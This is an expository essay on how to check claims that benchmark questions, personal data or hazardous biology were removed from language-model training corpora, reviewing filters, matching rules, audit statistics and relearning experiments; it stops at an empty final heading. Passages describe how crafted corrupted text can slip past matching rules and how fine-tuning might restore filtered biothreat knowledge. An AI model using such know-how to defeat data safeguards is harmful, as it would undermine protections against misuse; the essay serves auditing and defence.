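# Verifying that specific content is absent from web-scale training corpora

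## What it means to say that content is absent from a corpus

A large language model learns from a corpus, a body of text that now contains billions of documents, much of it copied from the web. Developers often say they removed certain content before training, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, the questions of a test on which they later report a score, or people's telephone numbers. Regulators, customers and the people whose numbers are involved may want evidence beyond the developer's statement. Such claims are hard to check because the corpora are enormous and the same content can appear in many forms.

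Liu (2025) illustrated the difficulty with a story in a conference talk, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* A writer, Paul, types the first half of an article into a chatbot and gets the second half back word for word. He goes to court, which orders the developer to show its data, and the developer hands over ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 57,000 years to read them. Paul therefore has to search by machine, and must first decide what counts as a match. A search for the exact string misses a copy with different capitals, a paraphrase or a translation into Chinese. The usual methods for finding near-duplicates still compare sequences of words, and Liu judged that comparing trillions of tokens by meaning would take too much computation.

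A single match is enough to show that an article is in a corpus, but a developer who claims it is absent needs every reasonable search to find nothing.

### How developers build a web corpus

Many corpora begin with data from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content, and a new crawl appears about once a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the whole collection holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, roughly ten times what the largest models use.

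*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese company Meituan turned twelve years of crawls into an English corpus of two trillion tokens. A program first extracts the main text of each page and discards menus, footers and advertisements. The team then removes exact copies, which it finds by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of every document. Next, it removes pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that break simple rules about length or the share of symbols, and pages that a small neural network scores poorly on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. Finally, it removes near-duplicates, which share most of their wording, and semantic duplicates, which repeat the same content in wording too different for the near-duplicate step to catch.

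| Stage in CuraWeb | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawls | 184.9 |
| Exact copies removed | 41.4 |
| Blocklisted sites removed | 39.1 |
| Rule-based filter | 34.2 |
| Filter by neural network | 23.2 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 7.97 |
| Semantic duplicates removed | 6.42 |

The team drew a weighted sample from the remaining documents to fill its two-trillion-token budget. Before training, a tokeniser replaces the text with numbers from a fixed vocabulary, and the developer packs those numbers into long sequences. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, a single sequence may hold documents from different sources. The model's input is therefore no longer a list of documents that anyone could browse.

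Processing removes more than 96% of the pages, but hardly any of these cuts are designed to exclude particular content. Deduplication keeps one copy of each text, so it makes repeated texts less frequent without removing them entirely. A quality filter may even favour dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rule-based filter because the older rules had removed too many formulas. A well-written page on virology would also be exempt, and would then be checked only by the neural network, which assigns a safety score.

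Training corpora have grown quickly. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, examined ten corpora of the previous generation. C4, one of the most widely used, held 365 million documents and 154 billion tokens, and RedPajama held 930 million documents and about one trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the corpus for the open model family of that name still had 12.7 billion documents after exact copies were removed, and 9.7 billion after two further rounds of deduplication. The training run in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) covered 20.7 trillion tokens, and the DeepSeek-V4 corpus has more than 32 trillion. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 36 trillion, but its successor, Qwen3.8, was released without a figure, as *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes. For some current models, then, outsiders don't know even the size of the corpus from which content is said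 to be absent.

### Where removed content can come back

Web pages are only part of what a model learns from. The fullest public account of the rest is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six open models. Four of them share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The team's own web collection contained 7.75 billion documents and 6.75 trillion tokens before selection for training. About ten trillion of the training tokens are synthetic, written by other models.

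Training continues after this main phase, which developers call pre-training. The largest K2 model went through mid-training on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and later through fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens of worked examples. The boundaries between stages are no longer clear. SK Telecom mixed instruction-style examples into late pre-training, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and DeepSeek's mid-training included agentic data, which shows a model carrying out tasks with tools. A statement that "the pre-training data" is clean may leave out the data used in later stages, or cover some of it by accident.

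Absence is especially hard to verify in synthetic text. For one part of its corpus, the K2 Team took about six million questions, retrieved eight web documents for each, and had an OpenAI model write 1.1 billion new documents from them, including memoranda and lesson plans. If a single source document slips past a filter, the model can repeat its content in many new wordings that a search for the original string would not find. The model can also introduce content it learned from its own training corpus, which the K2 Team never filtered.

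The team's measurements fit this worry. It scanned its data for benchmark questions and found the highest rates of contaminated documents, 0.026% and 0.017%, in two largely machine-written collections. In every other dataset with a match, the rate was 0.01% or lower. This evidence comes from one developer and covers one type of content, but it suggests that an audit confined to web pages would miss the collections with the highest contamination rates.

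### Dangerous knowledge, benchmark items and personal data

Liu argued that a definition of "in the training set" should match the consequence people care about. The consequences differ a good deal between the three kinds of target content (content that a developer claims to have removed).

Benchmark items are the easiest content to define. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so the developer knows every item word for word. The harm from a leak is an inflated score. Claims that benchmark items are absent still differ in which benchmarks they cover and what counts as a match. The K2 Team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matching documents only for the 18 on which it reports results. The rule in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) deletes a document that contains at least 30% of an item's distinct 13-grams, or runs of 13 consecutive tokens. A question of 112 tokens has up to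 100 such runs. A document could therefore quote 41 consecutive tokens of it, which contain 29 runs, and stay in the corpus. The K2 Team instead looks for shared runs of eight tokens and scores the overlap, and it acknowledges that its method will not find a paraphrased or translated question.

Some personal data, such as e-mail addresses and telephone numbers, follows patterns that a program can search for. Elazar and colleagues estimated that mC4-en, a corpus of 3.9 billion documents, contains 201 million e-mail addresses and four billion telephone numbers. Some matches are false. When the researchers checked 100 random matches of each type by hand, 92% of the e-mail addresses were real, compared with 66% of the telephone numbers and 44% of the IP addresses. The A.X K2 developers replaced each detected identifier with a placeholder and kept the rest of the document, so verifying absence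 in that case means looking for a string inside documents that are allowed to stay. Searching for identifiers also can't settle whether a corpus contains anything about a particular person, because a page can describe someone unmistakably without giving a name, number or address.

Dangerous knowledge is defined by topic, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, rather than by a list or a pattern. The concern is whether the trained model can help with that topic. *K2-Horizon* makes the general observation that knowledge of a topic is spread over many documents. A methods section, a textbook chapter and a forum post may each be harmless but together contain most of a protocol. The developer has to draw a line somewhere between a biology course and a recipe, and two competent people would not draw it in the same place. An auditor therefore cannot begin until the developer has written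 down where the line is.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single document containing the content proves that it is present in a corpus, and anyone can check that document. To show that the content is absent, an auditor can either search the entire corpus with a method that recognises the content in every form it might take, or inspect a random sample and derive a statistical bound on how much might remain.

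A program can search all ten trillion tokens of a corpus for an exact sentence and reliably establish that it does not occur, but the result covers only that sentence. As the definition of the content widens to include paraphrases, translations and scattered pieces of a topic, the search requires more judgements, some of them wrong. Even search by meaning, which Liu thought too resource-intensive, has become practical for part of a corpus (the K2 Team built such an index over 994 million documents), but similarity of meaning is a matter of degree, so someone still has to choose the cut-off.

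Four measures describe how well a filter or a check performs: prevalence, recall, false positive rate and precision. Suppose 100 documents in a corpus of one million hold the target content, a prevalence of 0.01%. A filter removes 90 of them, so its recall, the share of target documents it finds, is 90%. It also removes 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless documents, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags, is about 1%. Even with these rates, its precision, the share of removed documents that held the target content, is below 1% because the content is so rare in the corpus.

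The documents that the filter let through form the retained corpus, here 989,910 documents, with ten leftover documents among them. Now an auditor draws 100,000 of these at random and reads every one without error. The chance of meeting at least one leftover document is

1 − (1 − 100,000 / 989,910)¹⁰ ≈ 66%.

The power of a check is the chance that it detects the content when the content is present. If ten documents in a million contain the content, an auditor who reads 100,000 documents will find none of them about one time in three. At the same rate, a collection of 7.75 billion documents, the size of the K2 Team's web collection, would include about 78,000 documents with the content.

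### The three links of a full proof

Even if the auditor finds the corpus clean enough, a full proof requires two more things. The developer must show that it trained the model on this corpus and nothing else, and the finished model must behave like one that was never trained on the content.

Some developers now provide part of the evidence linking a corpus to a model. The Metis-1.6 models were trained on a sealed release of 806 files containing 805 billion tokens, and *Think Twice* (2026) gives the beginning of a cryptographic hash of that release. A hash published in full works as a commitment, because anyone who later obtains the files can recompute it, and changing a single character would produce a different result. However, it does not show what data the training run used, so a dishonest developer could publish the hash of a clean corpus and train on a dirtier one.

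Even honest developers find it hard to identify a single dataset as the corpus. The largest K2 model was trained on 7.05 trillion tokens of one mixture and then 8.05 trillion of another, because the run began before the team had finished all its data pipelines. Mid-training and fine-tuning followed, each with its own data. The team publishes 21.6 terabytes of training data, along with its logs and 380 intermediate versions of the models, which is far more than most developers offer. It does not redistribute the multilingual text or the public datasets that it took from others, so an auditor would have to get those elsewhere and confirm that the versions match.

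Anyone with access to the model can gather a different kind of evidence from its behaviour, without seeing the data. If Paul's chatbot continues the article word for word, he has good reason to doubt the developer's account of the corpus. If it fails to continue the article, that is much weaker evidence that the article is absent. The model may have learned the text but not reproduce it for the prompts Paul tried, or fine-tuning may have taught it to refuse. For benchmark questions and dangerous knowledge, a correct answer does not prove that the content was in the corpus, because a capable model can work out an answer that appeared nowhere in its training data.

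## Why deleting matching text may not delete the content

Every claim of absence depends on a rule for what counts as a match. The narrowest rule counts only identical strings, so it misses a copy of Paul's article with different capitalization. An n-gram rule counts any shared run of n words or tokens, so a smaller n makes it broader. A near-duplicate rule compares whole documents, often by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words (or short runs of words) found in both documents divided by the number found in either. A semantic-duplicate rule covers the same content in any wording, language or form. The broadest rule counts content as present if the corpus holds enough pieces for a model to infer it.

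### One question under every rule

Item 82 of MBPP, a benchmark of Python exercises for beginners, reads "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." The table compares its wording with six other texts, each treated as a separate document. Two texts count as near-duplicates here if their sets of words have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7.

| Text in the corpus | Exact string | 8-gram | 5-gram | Near-duplicate | Semantic duplicate | Enough pieces |
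|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, verbatim | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Find" changed to "compute" | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Given the radius of a ball, work out how much space it fills" | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| A German translation | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| A solution in the language C, without the question | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
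| A geometry page on "the volume of a sphere" and a lesson on writing functions | no | no | geometry page only | no | no | yes |

Changing one word of the ten-word question leaves unchanged runs of only four and five words, so the 8-gram rule misses the altered version. The near-duplicate rule finds it, because the two versions share eight of the ten distinct words across both, a similarity of 0.8. But that rule would miss even a verbatim copy in the middle of a long page of exercises, since the rest of the page lowers the similarity. A 13-gram rule, which several laboratories use, cannot match the question without its solution because the question is too short.

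In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a C solution to MBPP's sphere-volume problem in the training data of Olmo 3 and classed it as equivalent to the benchmark item. The function returns too small a volume because integer division in C makes 4/3 equal 1. Whoever writes the rule for what counts as the content has to decide whether to include faulty solutions. They also found a translated case, in which a Chinese comment asks for a dictionary to be sorted by value and one line of Python does it.

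### Deleting a text and training again

These gaps matter mainly if a model learns from the versions that a rule misses. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 sequences.

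Next, the team slid a 50-token window along the corpus, deleted every window that shared an n-gram with any of those sequences, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model were:

| Filter | Share of corpus kept | Deleted sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of all 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20-gram | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10-gram | 98.4% | 2.6% |
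| 5-gram | 69.1% | 1.1% |

With the exact filter, the share was between 40% and 48% for all four sizes of model.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues chose a few surviving sequences at random, searched the corpus for similar text, and found close variants of every one. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution survived the exact filter because the corpus also held copies with a missing comma, a lower-case "state", or "wherein" as two words. Other survivors were website templates, such as a genealogy site's standard questions about the origin of a surname, which the model had seen with thousands of other names filled in. Under the 5-gram filter, the survivors were mostly patterns that a model can complete without any source text, including the ten times table and the alphabet. As the filter became stricter, a comparison model trained on separate web data could complete a growing share of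 the survivors, which supports this reading. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a deleted text.

Most of the 40% therefore reflects a poor definition, because the content was still in the corpus in slightly different form. The figure does not apply to news articles or benchmark questions, because the experiment looked only at the openings of documents, where templates are common. The last 1% shows that a model's ability to complete a predictable text is no evidence that the developer failed to delete it.

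In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured the effect of such near-copies. They inserted 100-token sequences into books, fine-tuned a model on the books, and tested how well its behaviour distinguished the inserted sequences from new ones. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Ten identical copies gave 0.90, ten versions with four tokens replaced gave 0.87, and a single copy gave 0.59. A filter that deletes all but one of the identical copies would therefore remove most of their effect, but it would miss the altered versions, whose effect is nearly as large. In The Pile, a widely used open corpus, almost 30% of repeated sequences had at least one other version that differed by four tokens or fewer.

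Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, testing whether a model could learn a text from data that contained none of its n-grams. They chose recent passages of about 250 tokens, including part of a *New York Times* article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, and generated up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. When they replaced about half of the tokens at random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case generally worked too, because a tokeniser assigns different numbers to "dash" and "DAsh". Cutting the passage into short chunks mostly failed. When a method worked, a few steps of fine-tuning could be enough, and larger models generally did better.

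Nobody produces such data by accident, and Liu and colleagues did not achieve the same result with natural text. The result still matters to an auditor who distrusts the developer, because a developer who knows the matching rule in advance can write training data that passes it but teaches the content. An auditor who read a sample would see suspicious gibberish but might not recognise the article.

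### Semantic duplicates in an open corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues studied duplicates that arise without any such intent. They used Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They computed embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, for a 1% sample of its pre-training data and all of its fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each benchmark question, they drew 100 candidates per dataset from the closest 0.1% of passages and had a Google Gemini model judge each pair. A training item counted as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the benchmark question.

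Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. The team found none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in the data for the last stage of fine-tuning, although the Olmo developers had run a standard decontamination procedure. The developers have since corrected the error.

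The team calls its prevalence figures lower bounds because it searched little of the pre-training data and the Gemini judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test question. False positives could also inflate the figures, since one accepted candidate is enough to mark a question as duplicated. With 500 harmless candidates, a false positive rate of only 1% would produce five false matches. To reduce this risk, a second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs. The conclusion for MBPP hardly depends on this recheck, because about 40% of the close candidates were duplicates.

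Standard decontamination methods caught very few of the confirmed pairs. The best single method caught 6.5% for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP, and all methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo developers had already filtered the corpus, which may have removed some easier matches before the search began, so the same methods might do better on raw data.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of the MuSR mysteries. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the other half, about the same gain as from exact copies. Fine-tuning on passages that were close in the embedding space but not duplicates left accuracy at 65% to 69%. On ZebraLogic, however, rewritten puzzles barely helped, and one way of rewriting them lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

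The team then fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions, a dose based on what it had found for MBPP. That is more concentrated than it sounds, because the duplicates made up 5% of the examples. Compared with clean training, this raised accuracy on MuSR questions without duplicates by 10 to 11 points in three different models. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the cleanly trained model got worse late in training. Still, documents that a string search would miss can raise a benchmark score substantially.

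Spiesberger and colleagues also collected the matching rules that developers disclose:

| Model | Disclosed rule for benchmark questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13-grams |
| GPT-4 | shared substring of 50 characters |
| Qwen | 13-grams |
| Qwen 2.5-Math | 13-grams |
| Llama 3 | exact match |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10-grams |
| Gemini 2.5 | n-grams, and a semantic check with no method named |
| Olmo 3 | 13-grams, with further steps only where these match |
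| Claude Opus 4.5 | exact match, shared substring and 20-grams |

Every named method is lexical, so it compares strings rather than meanings. Even the disclosures are open to dispute. Liu and colleagues describe the Llama 3 rule as an overlap of eight tokens. The table covers models from 2020 to 2025, but the more recent *K2-Horizon* also relies on lexical matching.

Searching a translated corpus for English strings would give little evidence of whether it contains the test questions, so it matters whether decontamination happens before or after translation. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a trillion-token collection of texts translated across 36 languages. For a controlled training experiment, its developers decontaminated the English documents before translating them, but they did not decontaminate the corpus they released.

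### Content in scattered pieces

A model may learn a dangerous fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with meaningless names such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with. After fine-tuning, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and a typical food, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. Deleting every document that identified City 50337 as Paris would not have prevented this, because no document did.

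The researchers found similar inferences in all five of their tasks, which included working out a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs, but they called the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models and complex structures. The training data was also unusually helpful, with about 5,000 examples for each hidden place, all on the same narrow subject. A web corpus rarely contains so many examples focused on a single laboratory protocol.

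More recent evidence on a related skill suggests that models have a limited ability to combine scattered pieces of information. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could combine two learned facts without writing down the intermediate step, for example to give the birth year of a person whom the question identified only indirectly. At eight billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, most models stayed near random guessing. Larger models may do better, and a model that writes out its reasoning can take the steps one at a time. The risk that a model will combine scattered pieces is therefore real, but a corpus search cannot settle how serious it is for a particular model, because it depends on the model's ability as well as its data.

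### The cost of a broad definition

A developer could object that broad rules make absence impossible to prove and flag ordinary educational text, and the experiments support much of this objection. Filtering on 5-grams removed 31% of Liu and colleagues' corpus. They were filtering against 151,598 sequences at once, many of them common phrases, so filtering against a short list of distinctive benchmark questions would remove far less. But even for the sphere question alone, a 5-gram rule flags any geometry page that contains "the volume of a sphere".

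Semantic rules have a similar problem. When Spiesberger and colleagues sorted their confirmed duplicates by type, the largest group, 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP, consisted of different problems with the same underlying algorithm. One MBPP question about runs of zeros and ones matched an exercise on finding the largest sum within a list of numbers, which is standard in algorithms courses. A corpus without such exercises would be poor for teaching programming. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions also raised the score on a separate programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which suggests the model learned some programming along with the test.

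Unwanted passages often sit in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting every document that contains a matching passage also removes good data, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes from earlier work on data cleaning. Deleting only the passage keeps more of the good data, but a reader or a model may be able to reconstruct the passage from the surrounding text.

Finding no matches under a narrow rule still does not justify a claim of broad absence. A semantic rule cannot give certainty, but people can label a sample of pairs by hand and measure how often the judge errs, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with 190 pairs. An auditor can then estimate how much content may remain. This approach does not work only for the broadest rule, which counts even pieces of the content. Any corpus good enough to train a capable assistant for biologists contains pieces of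 dangerous protocols, so a claim that the pieces are absent is almost certainly false, and the useful claim is about what the model can do with them.

Other kinds of content need less broad matching. For a telephone number, an exact match that ignores spaces and punctuation is nearly enough. Showing that a benchmark score is free of contamination requires matching by meaning, preferably with a rule that separates reworded questions from exercises that merely share an algorithm.

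### What a checkable claim states

Some developers limit their claims to what their filtering can support. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a model for industrial purchasing whose developers used n-grams to filter the data against their own benchmark and 13 others. It adds that such filtering cannot fully eliminate paraphrases, and the developers decline to call the main benchmark a blind test. *FLUX* (2026) describes a similar lexical screen of about 62 million documents, which flagged 243, and concludes that it ensured "contamination-free inputs". The screen supports only the narrower claim that the developers removed documents whose wording overlapped with nine named benchmarks above a set threshold.

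A claim that content is absent can be checked if someone else can apply its matching rule to the same documents and get the same answer. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system for verifying factual claims, nearly meets this standard for a small dataset. Its developers removed any training claim whose estimated Jaccard similarity to a test claim was at least 0.7, or whose cosine similarity, which measures how close two embeddings are, was at least 0.90. To repeat the cosine test, an auditor also needs the exact embedding model, because another model would give the same two sentences a different score. If a language model decides what matches, the rule also needs to include the model's version, instructions and measured error rates. An n-gram rule needs to specify n, the tokeniser and the treatment of capitals and punctuation.

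The developer must also give the auditor the target items or a written definition of what the topic includes, and name the training stages that the check covered. It should say whether the check came before or after any translation or rewriting by a model, and whether whole documents or only passages were deleted. It should also list the forms of the content that the rule does not cover. For the sphere question, an honest claim might read: "No document in the pre-training or fine-tuning data shares eight consecutive words with this question, ignoring capitals and punctuation; we did not look for paraphrases, translations or solutions."

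## How filters work, what they miss and how much leftover text matters

Dangerous biology is a topic rather than a list of items, so a developer who wants to remove it needs a filter that can classify documents nobody has read. Several large developers say they filter their pre-training data for harmful content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed such statements and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how, or how well it had worked. They then built a filter and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without it.

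### A keyword list, then a classifier

The team wanted its models to lack knowledge that could help someone misuse biology. As a stand-in, it used the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public, expert-written multiple-choice benchmark whose questions relate to biological threats but are harmless in themselves. The benchmark comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the target subjects and 66,360 on general biology. The corpus contained about 410 million English web documents for pre-training and 89 million documents with more scientific text for mid-training.

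The filter first checks every document against a keyword blocklist. To build the list, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read 15,231 of the target papers and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The model then checked whether each term was relevant on its own. The team dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the corpus. They made up 91.58% of the pre-training documents and 90.64% of the mid-training documents.

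Documents with two or more terms go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores each chunk of a long document between 0 and 1. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the filter rejects the whole document.

That very low threshold reflects a choice to remove too much rather than too little. The blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of the mid-training documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, and raising its threshold to 0.5 reduced it to 2.02%. A developer could truthfully report having "filtered for dangerous biology" with any of these settings, so the claim means little unless the developer also reports the threshold.

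Building the filter and running both stages on the whole corpus took 0.83% of the computation used to train a model. About half of that went into generating synthetic documents. Running the finished classifier took about 0.25% of the training computation, so an auditor with access to the corpus could feasibly repeat the filtering.

### What the measured recall covers

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on labelled documents they had set aside. It caught 98.2% of the documents with target content (its recall), and 44% of the documents it flagged had such content. Their description of the classifier gives its training settings and threshold but no comparable error rates. Adding the classifier can't raise recall, because it can release documents that the blocklist caught but can't recover any that the blocklist missed. If the classifier recognised 95% of the target documents it received,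 the two stages' combined recall would be about 93%.

The 98% figure may not hold for the corpus itself, mainly because the test documents were so different from it. Of the 10,809 target documents in the test set, 9,782 were scientific papers or versions of papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams. The rest were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss them. In the published figures, adding the web pages to the test leaves the number of missed documents at about 194, while nearly every harmless page among them becomes a false alarm. The test therefore measured recall on papers and rewritten papers, but not how often the blocklist misses a web page, such as a forum post that explains a technique in everyday words and uses only one listed term.

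Non-English text is another gap. The team trained its classifier only on English text, and most of the blocklist consists of English phrases, although Latin species names and gene codes often stay the same in translation. This matters little for a corpus that is almost entirely English, but the measured recall does not show how well the filter would work on Chinese or Russian documents.

The labels came partly from Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote the keyword list and also decided which test web pages had target content. If the model fails to recognise some kind of hazardous passage, that kind may be missing from both the blocklist and the count of misses. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) acknowledge a similar weakness in the medical text experiments in *DETER*, where a single classifier both filtered the corpus and selected some of the evaluation documents.

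O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure their filter's accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would be too difficult. They infer that recall was high from how little the trained models knew. They also looked at a few randomly chosen documents that the filter had removed, and found articles about oil prices during the pandemic, a cancelled college basketball tournament and ways to protect software from copying. This check can reveal false alarms, but finding misses requires reading documents that the filter kept.

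### Testing a filter with planted documents

An auditor can plant documents to measure a filter's recall without labelling the corpus. They collect documents known to contain the target content, mix them into a copy of the unfiltered data, run the developer's filter and count how many of the planted documents it misses.

Suppose the filter's true recall on such documents is 99%. The chance that it catches all of 300 planted documents is then

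0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A filter with 99% recall would remove all 300 test documents only about 5% of the time, and a filter with lower recall would do so less often. An auditor who sees all 300 removed can therefore say with 95% confidence that recall is at least about 99%. If the filter misses one of the 300, that lower bound falls to about 98.4%. At the same confidence level, the auditor needs 59 documents without a miss to show recall of at least 95%, and about 3,000 to show at least 99.9%.

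The result holds only for documents like the planted ones. A test with three hundred journal abstracts doesn't measure how well the filter catches lecture transcripts or Russian forum posts, so the auditor needs a separate set for each important kind of document and each major language. The result can also depend on how the auditor obtains the documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on papers that a Llama model had rewritten, so the classifier might recognise planted documents written by that model more easily than text written by people.

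The developer should not see the planted documents in advance, since it could add their vocabulary to the blocklist. The auditor also needs to know which step removed each document. If the deduplication step deletes 40 planted documents because they resemble one another, that does not show whether the filter detects their content. Writing convincing documents takes experts, and writing them about the most dangerous material would be irresponsible, so the auditor would have to use milder text on neighbouring subjects and assume that the filter treats both alike.

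The auditor also needs an estimate of prevalence, because recall alone isn't enough to calculate how many target documents remain. If 1% of the 410 million pre-training documents in *Deep Ignorance* had target content, a filter with 99% recall would miss about 41,000 of them. Estimating prevalence requires a random sample.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on two versions of WMDP-Bio. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the first version, the team therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, and kept 868. For the second, the team compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer when the four options were not presented together.

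| Filter in pre-training | Filter in mid-training | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

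The filtered models lost little general knowledge. When the team scored the answers separately, all the filtered models performed close to chance, but on the multiple-choice version they stayed about ten points above it. They may have picked up tricks for spotting the likely answer, or learned something from general biology or leftover documents, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

They also can't show which filter left the least behind. With 868 questions, each multiple-choice score has a margin of error of about three points, more than most of the differences between the filters. Even the unfiltered model scored only 43% on the multiple-choice version, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, because the team trained it only until it reached 50% on the original benchmark. That low score leaves little room to detect partial knowledge.

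The team then tried to teach the models the missing content by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the comparison safeguards.

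The models could still use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt. The team had a model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Removing content from the corpus therefore does not stop a model with a search tool from helping a user who can find the right paper. It also means that an auditor's test of what a model learned must not supply the content or let the model look it up.

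### Why relearning speed is weak evidence

The fine-tuning result suggests a test of absence. If a safeguard only suppresses what a model has learned, a little training should bring it back, whereas a model that never learned it should need much more. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found this pattern in models with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning, a procedure meant to erase knowledge, a model that had learned biology needed 13 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model. A model trained without the articles labelled as biology needed 85 million.

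However, fast relearning does not prove that the content was in the corpus. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from a corpus and trained a model with about one billion parameters on the rest. The model then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This result is hard to compare with *Deep Ignorance* because predicting medical prose depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model may learn faster than the facts needed to answer an exam question. But it shows that the number of tokens needed depends heavily on the topic and the measure, so no single number separates models trained on the content from models that were not.

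Slow relearning is just as ambiguous. Glarou and Jaggi also trained a version in which, once every 50 steps, they adjusted the model to predict some of the removed medical documents worse. It needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as the model made with filtering alone. An auditor who treated slow relearning as a sign of absence would have wrongly concluded that this model's training had not used medical documents.

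Shilov and colleagues provide a similar example with a method called selective gradient masking. The model trains on the whole corpus, although text labelled as biology changes only a small reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes afterwards. The resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same number as a model whose corpus excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science. This measure did not distinguish the two models, even though one had trained on every biology article and the other on none.

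The test also requires an unfiltered model with the same design and training budget, so the auditor knows what level the filtered model has to reach. O'Brien and colleagues trained such a model at a modest scale. A developer of a very large model would have to pay for a second training run or extrapolate from smaller runs.

Relearning speed is more useful for judging how long a safeguard would delay an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in compute. This assumes the attacker already has suitable documents, and collecting them may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues report that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

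### How much leftover text a model can learn from

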